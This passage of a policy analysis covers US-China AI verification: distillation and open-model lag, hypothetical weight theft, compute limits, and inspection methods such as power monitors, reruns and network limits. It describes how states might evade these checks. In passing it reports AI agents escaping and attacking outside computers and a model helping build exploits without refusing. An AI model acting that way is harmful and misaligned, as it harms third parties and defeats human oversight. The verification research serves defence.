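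Sources disagree about how much of China's catch-up this explains. The same American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in which account is believed.

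The advisory is weaker evidence on this question than its tone suggests. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Three of the twelve (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in August and September 2025, after that period, according to release dates compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Most of the others also came out after the original R1. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may mean the later versions. But the list can't show how much distillation contributed to the original R1.

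The quantities also suggest that distillation plays a limited role. Ten billion tokens would be less than a tenth of one percent of the 15.6 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Distilled answers can sharpen a model in the last stages of training, but a developer still has to do most of the training first. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar concession in April when he wrote that foreign developers who distil American models cannot replicate their full capabilities, though they can sell something similar for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

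Still, a model acquires much of its skill at coding and reasoning in the late stages of training, and distillation can transfer that skill quickly. The agencies write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's figures, Fable 5 came out around 9 June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. If both accounts are right, and Moonshot had no earlier access, the data went from Fable 5 into K3 in about five weeks. Distillation probably accounts for a good part of how quickly followers catch up in particular skills, and a smaller part of their underlying general ability. Falling computing requirements also help followers.

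Distillation through a company's own service leaves logs on that company's computers, which allow it to count the queries. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries. The agencies advise companies to look for accounts whose usage immediately jumps to the maximum, to share their findings with one another, and to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which makes the copied data less useful.

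The logs show that answers went out, but not who ultimately trained on them. They belong to the company, so a treaty inspector would see them only if the company shared them. There are no logs when the teacher is an open-weight model running on the developer's own machines. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. Even if a company stops a distiller from getting new answers, it can't recall the ones it has already sent.

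### How far behind the followers are

Raschka made the newest measurement using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests and is meant to stay comparable over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached 337 on about 1 September, so the lag was 93 days. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

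Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI uses its own combined scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests.

| Who measured, and when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model with best public closed model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models with closed frontier, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
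| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American frontier | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, covering 2023 onwards | Chinese models with American frontier, average | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

A Chinese company can use its model before it publishes the weights, so the Chinese lag may be shorter than the open-weight lag. Artificial Analysis had already tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October. On Raschka's scale, Moonshot was therefore at most 56 days behind the first closed model to reach that level. The American lead may be longer than any of these figures, because they count only publicly available models, and laboratories may have better ones that they have not released.

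The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, from the previous August, and the top is above the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Taken literally, the range means this model's lag could be anything from zero to eight months, although errors that affect every model alike would cancel out.

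A more worrying weakness is that developers can train for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its other scale, the Intelligence Index, so that 60 percent of it uses private questions or answers, and the gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reported that Sridhar Ramaswamy, who runs the cloud company Snowflake, asked whether open models had really been catching up or the old tests had leaked.

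Leaks are probably only part of the explanation. Artificial Analysis also changed the subjects, adding harder scientific work, and scores on the old and new versions are in different units. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the old version in July, while its successor scored 46 on the new one. But the two comparisons of public and private tests agree, so a lag of two or three months on a general index is more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate.

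### Months on an index and months in use

An average can hide uneven abilities. When Kimi K3 came out, users comparing models' answers side by side on the Arena website ranked it above Claude Fable 5 for building the visible parts of web pages, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes found that K3 performed well below the latest frontier models on hacking tasks. The hacking result would matter more for an agreement meant to prevent dangerous uses.

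The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the unevenness. A student model learns best from the kinds of outputs its teacher readily produces, and American companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks. K3 itself helped the testers develop exploits without refusing. A weaker model that never refuses can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that usually does.

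A month of lag also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. At that rate, a follower four months behind today trails by nearly as much capability as one eight months behind in 2023.

A model's practical value can jump when it crosses some threshold of reliability. R1 was 130 days behind on release and Kimi K3 was 95, not a large difference. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, while K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. If so, the lag that matters is the time until an open model is good enough for a given job. AI Frontiers makes a related argument about states, that if slightly older open models suffice for most military and illicit purposes,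 controlling the newest ones achieves less.

Evidence about how much open models are used is mixed. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for programmers handled at the end of March. But VnExpress cites an estimate by Dax Raad, co-founder of the software company OpenCode, that one rack of Nvidia servers could have handled nearly all the DeepSeek traffic passing through the marketplace OpenRouter on 27 October. OpenRouter serves only part of the market, and DeepSeek is only one of the developers of open models, so both figures may be right.

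### If a state stole the best model

Suppose an intelligence agency copies the weights and training code of the world's best model without its developer noticing. Leading companies don't publish the size of their models, so Kimi K3 can stand in for the stolen one.

The agency could run the model the same day. Three servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, together have about 3.4 terabytes of memory, enough for the model's 2.8 terabytes of weights. K3 uses an estimated 50 billion of its weights for each token, so generating each token takes about 10¹¹ operations. If each chip manages a tenth of its theoretical maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second, it produces 1,000 tokens a second. At K3's usual speed of 62 tokens a second per user, the 24 chips could run nearly 400 agents at once.

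An outsider would have little hope of spotting such a small installation. The agency could use the model to look for software flaws or analyse intercepted messages. It could also train away the model's refusals with modest hardware, and distil the model without needing fraudulent accounts, facing usage limits or appearing in anyone else's logs. Its engineers could read the code and learn in weeks what might otherwise have taken them years of hiring and experiments.

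Running a large number of agents or training a large model would take many chips. A million agents would need about 62,000 at the same rate. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling its K3 model because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The 24 chips would need about 125 years to repeat a training run the size of Llama 3.1's. To build a better model, the state would also need computing power for the many smaller experiments that come before the main run.

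Even with enough chips, the agency would lack the training data and the judgement of the people who wrote the code. The stolen model could make up for some of this by explaining the code and generating practice problems, and it will do so better as models improve. But it would not include what the company discovered after the theft, so in an open race it would soon be out of date. If open-weight models trail by three or four months, the theft gains the agency only that much time over waiting and downloading one, or perhaps eight to ten months if the private tests are the better guide.

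Under an agreement to pause, a stolen copy of a company's model would keep its value, because the company would not be releasing anything better. The thief could try to build on it while everyone else paused. Inspectors would not see the theft, but they might detect the thousands of chips needed for a new training run.

### Which parts of "fast" and "invisible" hold

| Channel | Fast? | Who can see it? | Can anyone reverse it? |
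|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | Days to learn, weeks or months to apply | Everyone sees the paper, few see its use | No |
| Staff who move | Months | Employers and governments | No, but governments can restrict further moves |
| Released weights | Hours | Everyone | No |
| Stolen weights | Hours | The victim, if it notices | No |
| Distillation | Weeks | The company providing the answers, unless the teacher is open-weight | No, but the company can cut off supply |
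| Rediscovery | Unpredictable, often months | Nobody, apart from any trace the experiments leave | No |

Premise 2 is largely true, at least while the leaders keep producing things to copy. Premise 3 is too broad. Releases are public, and both job moves and most distillation leave records. But companies and governments hold most of those records and have their own reasons to keep them private, and the records often come to light after the transfer is complete. A treaty inspector would have almost no way to detect theft or rediscovery, and a single undetected theft is enough to give another state the best model.

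## What an agreement can regulate: knowledge, models, computing power or conduct

A stolen model, or any other leak of know-how, undermines some agreements more than others, depending on what they regulate. The main things an agreement could regulate are what people know, which models exist, how much computing power (compute) developers use and for what, and how developers behave.

| Object | Example of a rule | What someone has to observe | Does the spread of know-how alone defeat the check? |
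|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No research into AI that improves itself without human direction | What researchers study, including in small experiments | Almost entirely |
| Models | No state keeps a model that passes an agreed test of ability to help make biological weapons | Every copy of the weights | Yes for possession, no for use on a large scale |
| Compute | No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | How many chips exist, where they are and what they run | No, though better methods reduce the compute needed |
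| Conduct | Developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release and report serious incidents within three days | Test records, released models and incidents | No, though it adds to the number of developers to watch |

Some proposals try to regulate research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. A research ban can be partly checked, since an employee may report a secret programme and researchers have to test their ideas. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions limits on algorithmic experiments that need a lot of computing power, but such limits are rules about compute. If a small team can test an idea on a few dozen chips, verification depends on a team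 member reporting the work.

Rules about models are easier to check when they cover the models a state declares. Inspectors could run safety tests on a declared model, but they would learn nothing about an undeclared one stored elsewhere. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might also recognise an inspector's questions from their wording or internet address and arrange for a harmless answer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, because nobody can yet reliably interpret what happens inside them.

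Rules on conduct can cover activities as different as product testing and military decisions. A company that tests a product before release leaves documents, and outsiders can examine the product. By contrast, the rule that Trump and Xi agreed on in November, that humans must be involved in major military operations, concerns decisions inside armed forces. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied how inspectors might check a related rule for drones and other machines. Inspectors would examine only the parts that AI must not control, such as the release of weapons, and record a digital fingerprint of the software to reveal later changes. A sensor could also monitor the radiation that the electronics emit while running code. These methods require access to individual weapons, and CSET says they need more research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an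 Oxford report, describes some schemes for data centres as workable but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons. Those obstacles would remain even if only two armies knew how to build such weapons.

### Why most proposals choose computing power

The usual case for regulating compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which lists four properties of compute that algorithms, data and finished models mostly lack.

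Outsiders can detect a large training run because it uses so much electricity. Nvidia has sold recent chips in liquid-cooled racks of 72, and each rack draws about 120 kilowatts. Ten thousand of those chips would use nearly 17 megawatts, not counting the power needed to cool the building.

**Suppliers can withhold computing power.** Chipmakers can refuse to ship chips, as American export restrictions require. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that this also makes computing power politically contentious. The ability to withhold chips is less useful for checking a pact than for punishing violations, because a state that depends on foreign chips has more to lose if others catch it cheating.

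**Inspectors can count it.** The most work that a group of chips can do is

maximum FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s running for 90 days could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the theoretical rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, or 3 × 10²⁵ at the 40 percent of that rate that developers achieve in practice. A state with only those chips could not secretly finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The same chip works about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so a treaty would have to specify which numerical precision its limit assumes. Analysts can also estimate the total stock of chips from outside. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023.

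**A few firms dominate the supply.** One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. To print the finest circuits, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors with access to the records of a handful of companies could learn where most advanced chips first went. Chips made in China are the important exception, because inspectors would need the Chinese government's consent to visit the factories.

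The UN board adds a fifth property, that advanced AI needs a great deal of compute. It estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. Critics who accept the other four properties can still dispute this one, because gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. If a few hundred chips were enough to train a dangerous model, counting chips would achieve little.

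Compute is also popular because the alternatives are hard to define. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe. But it finds that AI safety is currently too poorly understood for that, so it uses limits on training compute as a proxy. This is a reasonable choice for a first treaty, but a state could obey the limit and still build a dangerous system. Baker and colleagues likewise concede that a ceiling in FLOP may not fully capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities.

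### What a limit on compute misses

A limit on new training runs does not affect models that people have already downloaded. Anyone with 24 suitable chips can run Kimi K3, while Baker and colleagues design their checks for thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They chose that scale partly to avoid intruding on small companies and people's home computers, and they suggest that a practical threshold might be hundreds of thousands of chips. But they acknowledge that an advanced model may be dangerous even when it runs on a small scale. A single copy might be dangerous if it helped a skilled group plan an attack.

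Small amounts of compute can also change a model after inspectors have approved it. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify a rule about 90 percent of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. A state could train a model under supervision, take a copy elsewhere, and train it a little more on biological data or make it stop refusing dangerous requests. Some military uses need only small, specialised models.

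A developer can also rent chips in a country that has not joined the agreement, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this could defeat checks that rely on where hardware is. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore have to cover their companies' use of foreign data centres or include the countries where those centres are located.

How serious these gaps are depends on the agreement's purpose. If states want to slow the arrival of more capable models, as Amodei proposes, compute is a good target because the next model will probably need a large training run and many experiments. If they want to stop criminals from misusing today's open-weight models, a limit on compute comes too late, and defences such as fixing software flaws or screening orders for synthetic DNA would probably do more.

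### What inspectors would have to establish

Early research on verification mostly listed possible methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) described ten methods for detecting training runs and data centres that break the rules.

Five of the methods were national technical means: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, monitoring of electricity use, customs data and financial intelligence. Three required access: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two, automatic location tracking and automatic reports of forbidden use, depended on special features in the chips.

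Wasil and colleagues also considered how a state might evade the first five methods. It could build a data centre underground and pump the heat into a lake, or put it inside a power station to disguise its electricity use. It could buy chips through shell companies, use older ones, or make its own. It could also keep its staff small and secretive, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. They considered no single verification method foolproof, but expected a combination to cover some of the gaps. Their list did not include a way to tell whether a given combination was complete.

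Baker and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, answered that question in July 2025 by working backwards from what a verifier needs to know. Each state would declare its large groups of chips and what it used them for. The verifier would then have to establish two things:

- **The declared uses comply.** The chips really did the work that the state reported, and the resulting models, data and code meet the rules.
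- **There are no large undeclared uses.** Known data centres are not doing extra work in secret, and the state has no large hidden data centre or scattered collection of chips that it could use for a violation.

If both are true, all large-scale use of AI chips complies with the agreement, whatever the state's researchers know. This is the most direct answer to the critics' argument, but it applies only to activities that need many chips.

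The framework also implies that a state would cheat where detection is least likely. Suppose inspectors have an 80 percent chance of catching a false declaration, a forbidden model or secret work in a known data centre, but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre. A sensible cheat would build a hidden one. The 20 percent chance of catching it is below the 25 percent needed for deterrence in the earlier example, where the loss from being caught was three times the gain from cheating successfully. Better inspections of declared sites would not raise that chance. A state might also split a violation between a known site and a hidden one, keeping each part below the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each threshold at half the overall limit to prevent this.

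They describe six sets of methods, which they call layers, each meant to cover the whole task independently:

1. Security features inside AI chips would keep signed records of what the chips had run.
2. Network taps, which both sides had examined, would sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors would measure signs of activity such as power use, while separate trusted computers repeated samples of the declared work.
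4. Whistleblower programmes would protect and reward staff who reported violations to the verifier.
5. Interviews with staff might expose lies or inconsistent accounts.
6. Intelligence agencies would look for violations with spies, intercepted communications and hacking.

The methods that rely on people are closest to ready. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement, and interviews and intelligence work have a long history. It is unclear how well any of them would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

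Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until much more work is done on them. They doubt that the security features in current and next-generation chips would withstand a determined state. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, but engineers still have to develop suitable devices and ways of analysing the results. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether hardware-based checks between states are feasible. The most optimistic experts it cites thought the checks would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to produce at scale, and the most pessimistic thought them impossible.

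Six layers may also give less protection than six independent ones would. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and spies each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project. If those chances are independent, at least one method succeeds about 66 percent of the time. But a government that can frighten its engineers into silence can probably also coach them for interviews, and hide the project from spies by employing very few people. The combined chance could then be much closer to 30 percent. Technical methods would add more because they fail for different reasons, which is a good reason to develop them even though staff-based methods are available sooner.

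### A joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers

Both sides must trust a monitoring device for it to be of much use, so it matters that researchers from rival countries have begun to work on verification together. On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Its twelve authors include the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding, Wang Dong of Peking University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

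Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation between the two countries and examine how to turn broad goals for AI into "concrete, checkable claims". They discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These appear to correspond roughly to the UN board's earlier distinction between audits by people, records that are mathematically hard to falsify, and hardware that reports how developers use it.

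Shih and colleagues write that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry. They also consider how the two countries could pursue verification research that both would trust. Their collaboration is evidence that specialists on both sides can agree on what needs checking, but it is much weaker evidence about whether either government would let inspectors in, since the researchers can't commit anyone to that.

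### Why a duty to report needs less verification than a cap

States could begin with an agreement that needs less trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out chips would check that a developer had done so before giving it access to large amounts of computing power. The verifier would then have a second source of information, except when a developer or government owns its chips.

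A duty to notify makes hidden data centres a less serious problem, although a state could still train a model without telling anyone. A state that breaks a cap gains a forbidden model, while one that breaks a notification rule gains only secrecy about a model it could have built openly. Suppose secrecy is worth a tenth as much as the forbidden model, and the penalty is a third as large. In the earlier formula, G falls from 1 to 0.1 and L from 3 to 1, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating drops from 25 percent to about 9 percent.

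Honest notifications are also useful when other notifications are missing, because each government still learns something about its rival's plans. A cap, by contrast, gives a state little benefit if the rival secretly exceeds it. To check a notification, the verifier may only need to confirm that a run took place roughly as described. Baker and colleagues note that, for a positive claim like this, a verifier could skip or simplify some of the checks they describe.

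Incident reporting requires even less. When an AI agent escapes and attacks foreign computers, its home government may want to warn the other government quickly so that nobody mistakes the accident for a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok (2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) that a US-Chinese alert system would not require the two countries to establish strategic trust first. Sun proposed named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures.

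A government lacks this motive when an incident is embarrassing or reveals a secret military project. If the incident harms outsiders, they may report it themselves, as the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July could have done. If it stays inside a laboratory, the other government has almost no way to know whether an incident was concealed or none occurred. A reporting rule therefore works best for accidents that both sides already have reason to discuss.

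Even then, an alert system depends on officials answering. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In mid-November 2026, public statements about the new AI channel still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that an alert system was easily achievable but would do little to reduce competition. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to also use the wider AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which could make a later limit on training easier to check.

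## Checking declared data centres

Any limit on training depends on what inspectors can learn inside the data centres a state declares. This is difficult because operators can use the same H100 chips to train a model and later to run it for customers. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an operator can switch between them by loading different software. An inspector who counts 10,000 chips knows how much computing the state could do with them, but still has to find out whether it is using them for training.

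### What a visit can establish

A visit does settle some things. Inspectors could work through a site in roughly this order:

1. Count the chips and read their model and serial numbers, which gives the most computing the site could do in a month.
2. Trace the cables. Thousands of chips with fast links between racks can easily train a large model together, while isolated racks would struggle.
3. Compare the electricity supply with the chip count. If the site draws much more power than the declared chips and their cooling need, it probably contains equipment that the inspectors haven't seen.
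4. Leave seals and cameras behind, so that later visits show whether anyone has moved, replaced or rewired the chips.

None of this shows what the chips computed last week. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still consider visits valuable because they could start immediately. They argue that access can often replace missing technology. For example, a chip that reports its own location would probably need better tamper protection than chips have now, but an inspector with a camera can already confirm where a chip is.

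Counting the chips may almost be enough to check a small site. At the rate developers achieve in practice, 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. But twenty such sites working together could do it in a month. Scher and Thiergart expect training spread over many sites to become easier, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

A visit can also confirm that a data centre is switched off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would be fairly easy to check but extremely expensive, because it would stop permitted services as well as training. More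 elaborate methods are meant to allow checks while the machines stay on.

### How training differs from serving customers

Chips exchange far more data during training than during inference. In training, thousands of chips process different pieces of text at the same time and combine their corrections to the model's weights after each step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one set of corrections takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Chips running inference for customers mostly receive and send text, which amounts to far less data.

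Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* shows how much less bandwidth text services need than training does. Google processed about 480 trillion tokens a month on the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s. That is about 6,000 tokens a second for a rack of 100 chips, or some 20 kilobytes of text. The fast links between racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second. An agreement could limit each rack to 100 kilobytes a second and leave text services largely unaffected. At that speed, sending a single set of corrections for a Llama-sized model would take three months, and a training run needs many thousands of these sets.

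Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising because inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. In their example, groups of 128 chips have fast connections to one another and very slow ones to everything else. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing equipment.

Limiting how fast data can move through the cables would not be enough by itself, though, because researchers have developed training methods that exchange far less data. Also, in reinforcement learning, the late stage of training in which a model practises on problems, much of the computing is inference, as the model generates attempts. A rack doing this looks much like a rack serving customers, so inspectors would also want to know which model the chips are running and who receives the answers.

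Electricity use is another clue to what a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing into a GPU (the kind of chip used for most AI) for 23.4 hours while it idled, trained models and ran them (inference). Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the readings from permitted work alone, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training interleaved with declared inference, typically within three seconds.

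The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor with the same error rate, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour and would need a second test to tell them from real violations. Inspectors would also have to supervise the initial recording of permitted work, since Kimpson found that if a chip was used for training during that recording, the monitor could miss later violations.

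*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), published a month earlier, was less encouraging. It calculated how much hidden computing a power reading can rule out when the operator is actively trying to deceive the auditor. For Nvidia's A100 chip, the reading could rule out none in the worst case, because it was compatible with hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. Even one specific disguise analysed in the paper hid at least 41 percent of capacity. The two results are compatible, since recognising five known disguises is easier than excluding every possible one, and a state with a large budget would look for a disguise outside those five. Power sensors would provide useful warnings, but a treaty shouldn't rely on them alone.

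### Records and random reruns

A more direct check is to make the operator keep a record of every job and then repeat some of the jobs. For each job, the operator stores the input, the output and the identity of the model, and gives the verifier a hash of the record. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash, but even a slight change to the file produces a different hash, so the operator can't secretly rewrite the record once the verifier has its hash.

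Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to hand over the matching records, and a separate computer reruns those jobs. If the declared model doesn't produce the declared output, something in the record is false.

Suppose a fraction f of the jobs breaks the rules and the verifier audits n of them. The chance of catching at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 1 percent and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The size of the data centre hardly matters, since 300 audits give the same assurance about a billion jobs as about a million. Rarer violations need more audits. If only 0.1 percent of jobs break the rules, 300 audits have a 26 percent chance of catching one, barely above the 25 percent needed for deterrence in the earlier example. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*,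 calculate that 3,200 audits would raise the chance to 96 percent. Doing 300 audits a day for a month would raise it above 99.9 percent.

If a verifier picks records at random, its chance of finding a violation depends on what counts as a job. A month of customer service might produce a billion short records and a training run only one, which the verifier would almost never pick. The verifier should therefore sample in proportion to chip time. A violation that uses 1 percent of the chip-hours then has a 95 percent chance of appearing in 300 draws, however few records it fills.

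Reruns used to be an imperfect check because the same job rarely gave exactly the same numbers on two computers. Chips round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added affects the result. If a machine kept only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would come to 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) would come to 1,010. AI chips split long sums into parts and add them in an order that depends on the hardware and software. Auditors have therefore had to accept approximate matches, which leaves a dishonest operator some room to alter the work.

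*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) largely removes this excuse. Cankaya found that the rounding is repeatable if the auditor knows the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the chip handled together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step. Cankaya's program, which runs on ordinary processors, predicted the output of four types of Nvidia chip to the last bit, so an audit becomes pass or fail. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, which a treaty could prohibit.

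The complete test used a model with 4 billion weights, about a hundredth the size of the largest Llama 3.1, so engineers still have to show that the method works on leading models. The method also covers only inference. For permitted training runs, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme in which the operator regularly saves the weights and records which data it used, and the verifier repeats the training between two saved points. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the same principle to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Each stretch of training can be repeated from its own saved starting point, so several computers can check different stretches at once. Even so, repeating one hour of a 16,000-chip run on 160 similar chips would take about 100 hours.

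Random audits have a more basic limit, because they can only check work that has left a record. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It would hash all traffic in both directions, so the operator would have to account for anything that crossed the boundary. This would make it hard to send out the results of secret work, though it would not stop the work inside the building. Guards would also have to watch the doors, since a large model fits on a portable drive, and the proposal assumes this kind of physical monitoring. The team has published a design but has not yet finished a device. It expects a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few engineers' time for a few months.

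### Accounting for the rest of the chip time

Another way to find unrecorded work is to add up the recorded work and see how much chip time is left. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified jobs account for 6.9 million of them, at most 300,000 remain for anything else. The verifier can estimate how long each type of job takes by timing the reruns.

Idle chips are harder to account for because they have no work to repeat. One solution would be to set them tasks. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes challenge calculations that a chip has to finish within a set time and that are difficult to hand to a weaker or more distant machine. A chip that keeps finishing them on time has little capacity left for anything else. This would use some electricity, but the check would rely on a measurement instead of the operator's word.

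Clymer spent about a week studying how strict checks on inference would have to be to substantially slow training with today's algorithms, a question related to how much unexplained time is tolerable. Clymer concluded that meeting any one of three standards would probably be enough, but that no prototype had met any of them.

| Standard | Closest result from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Verified work accounts for more than 95 percent of computation | Power readings combined with reruns leave up to 5.9 percent unexplained in the best case (Kimpson and colleagues) |
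| Reruns leave less than 0.01 percent of outgoing data unexplained, compared with about 1 percent in earlier prototypes | Exact reproduction of a small model's calculations on four types of chip (Cankaya) |
| The operator wipes the chips' memory every few minutes | No comparable result; Clymer considered it possibly impractical |

The 95 percent standard assumes that a state may have about 5 percent of its chips in undeclared sites. Cheating below that level in a declared data centre would add little to what the state could do in those sites. Kimpson and colleagues account for 94.1 percent, but only under the conditions that restrict the operator most, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work at the same settings. That suggests power readings are much more useful with reruns than alone.

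Cankaya's result is promising for the second standard, because an exact match leaves no rounding errors in which to hide other data. Information could still be hidden in permitted traffic in other ways, such as in the timing of messages, which the proposed cable device is meant to control. To meet the third standard, a wipe would have to be nearly perfect, because a small model of one gigabyte would fit in 0.005 percent of the combined memory of a hundred chips with 192 gigabytes each.

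In a later addition to the post, Clymer was more hopeful, writing that exact reruns and checks on memory were probably workable at short notice. The standards still rest on one researcher's rough estimates and are tied to current training methods. Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find methods that worked despite the restrictions, but says this guess would not be reliable if AI was doing much of the research by then.

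A given percentage of unaccounted chip time also becomes less reassuring as the number of chips grows. Five percent of 3 million H100s is 150,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 days. Spare time scattered across thousands of busy servers with slow connections would be much less useful than 150,000 chips in one hall, so accounting works best alongside limits on network traffic. But if a treaty sets a fixed ceiling in FLOP, the tolerated percentage would have to shrink as states add chips.

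### Checks that protect secrets

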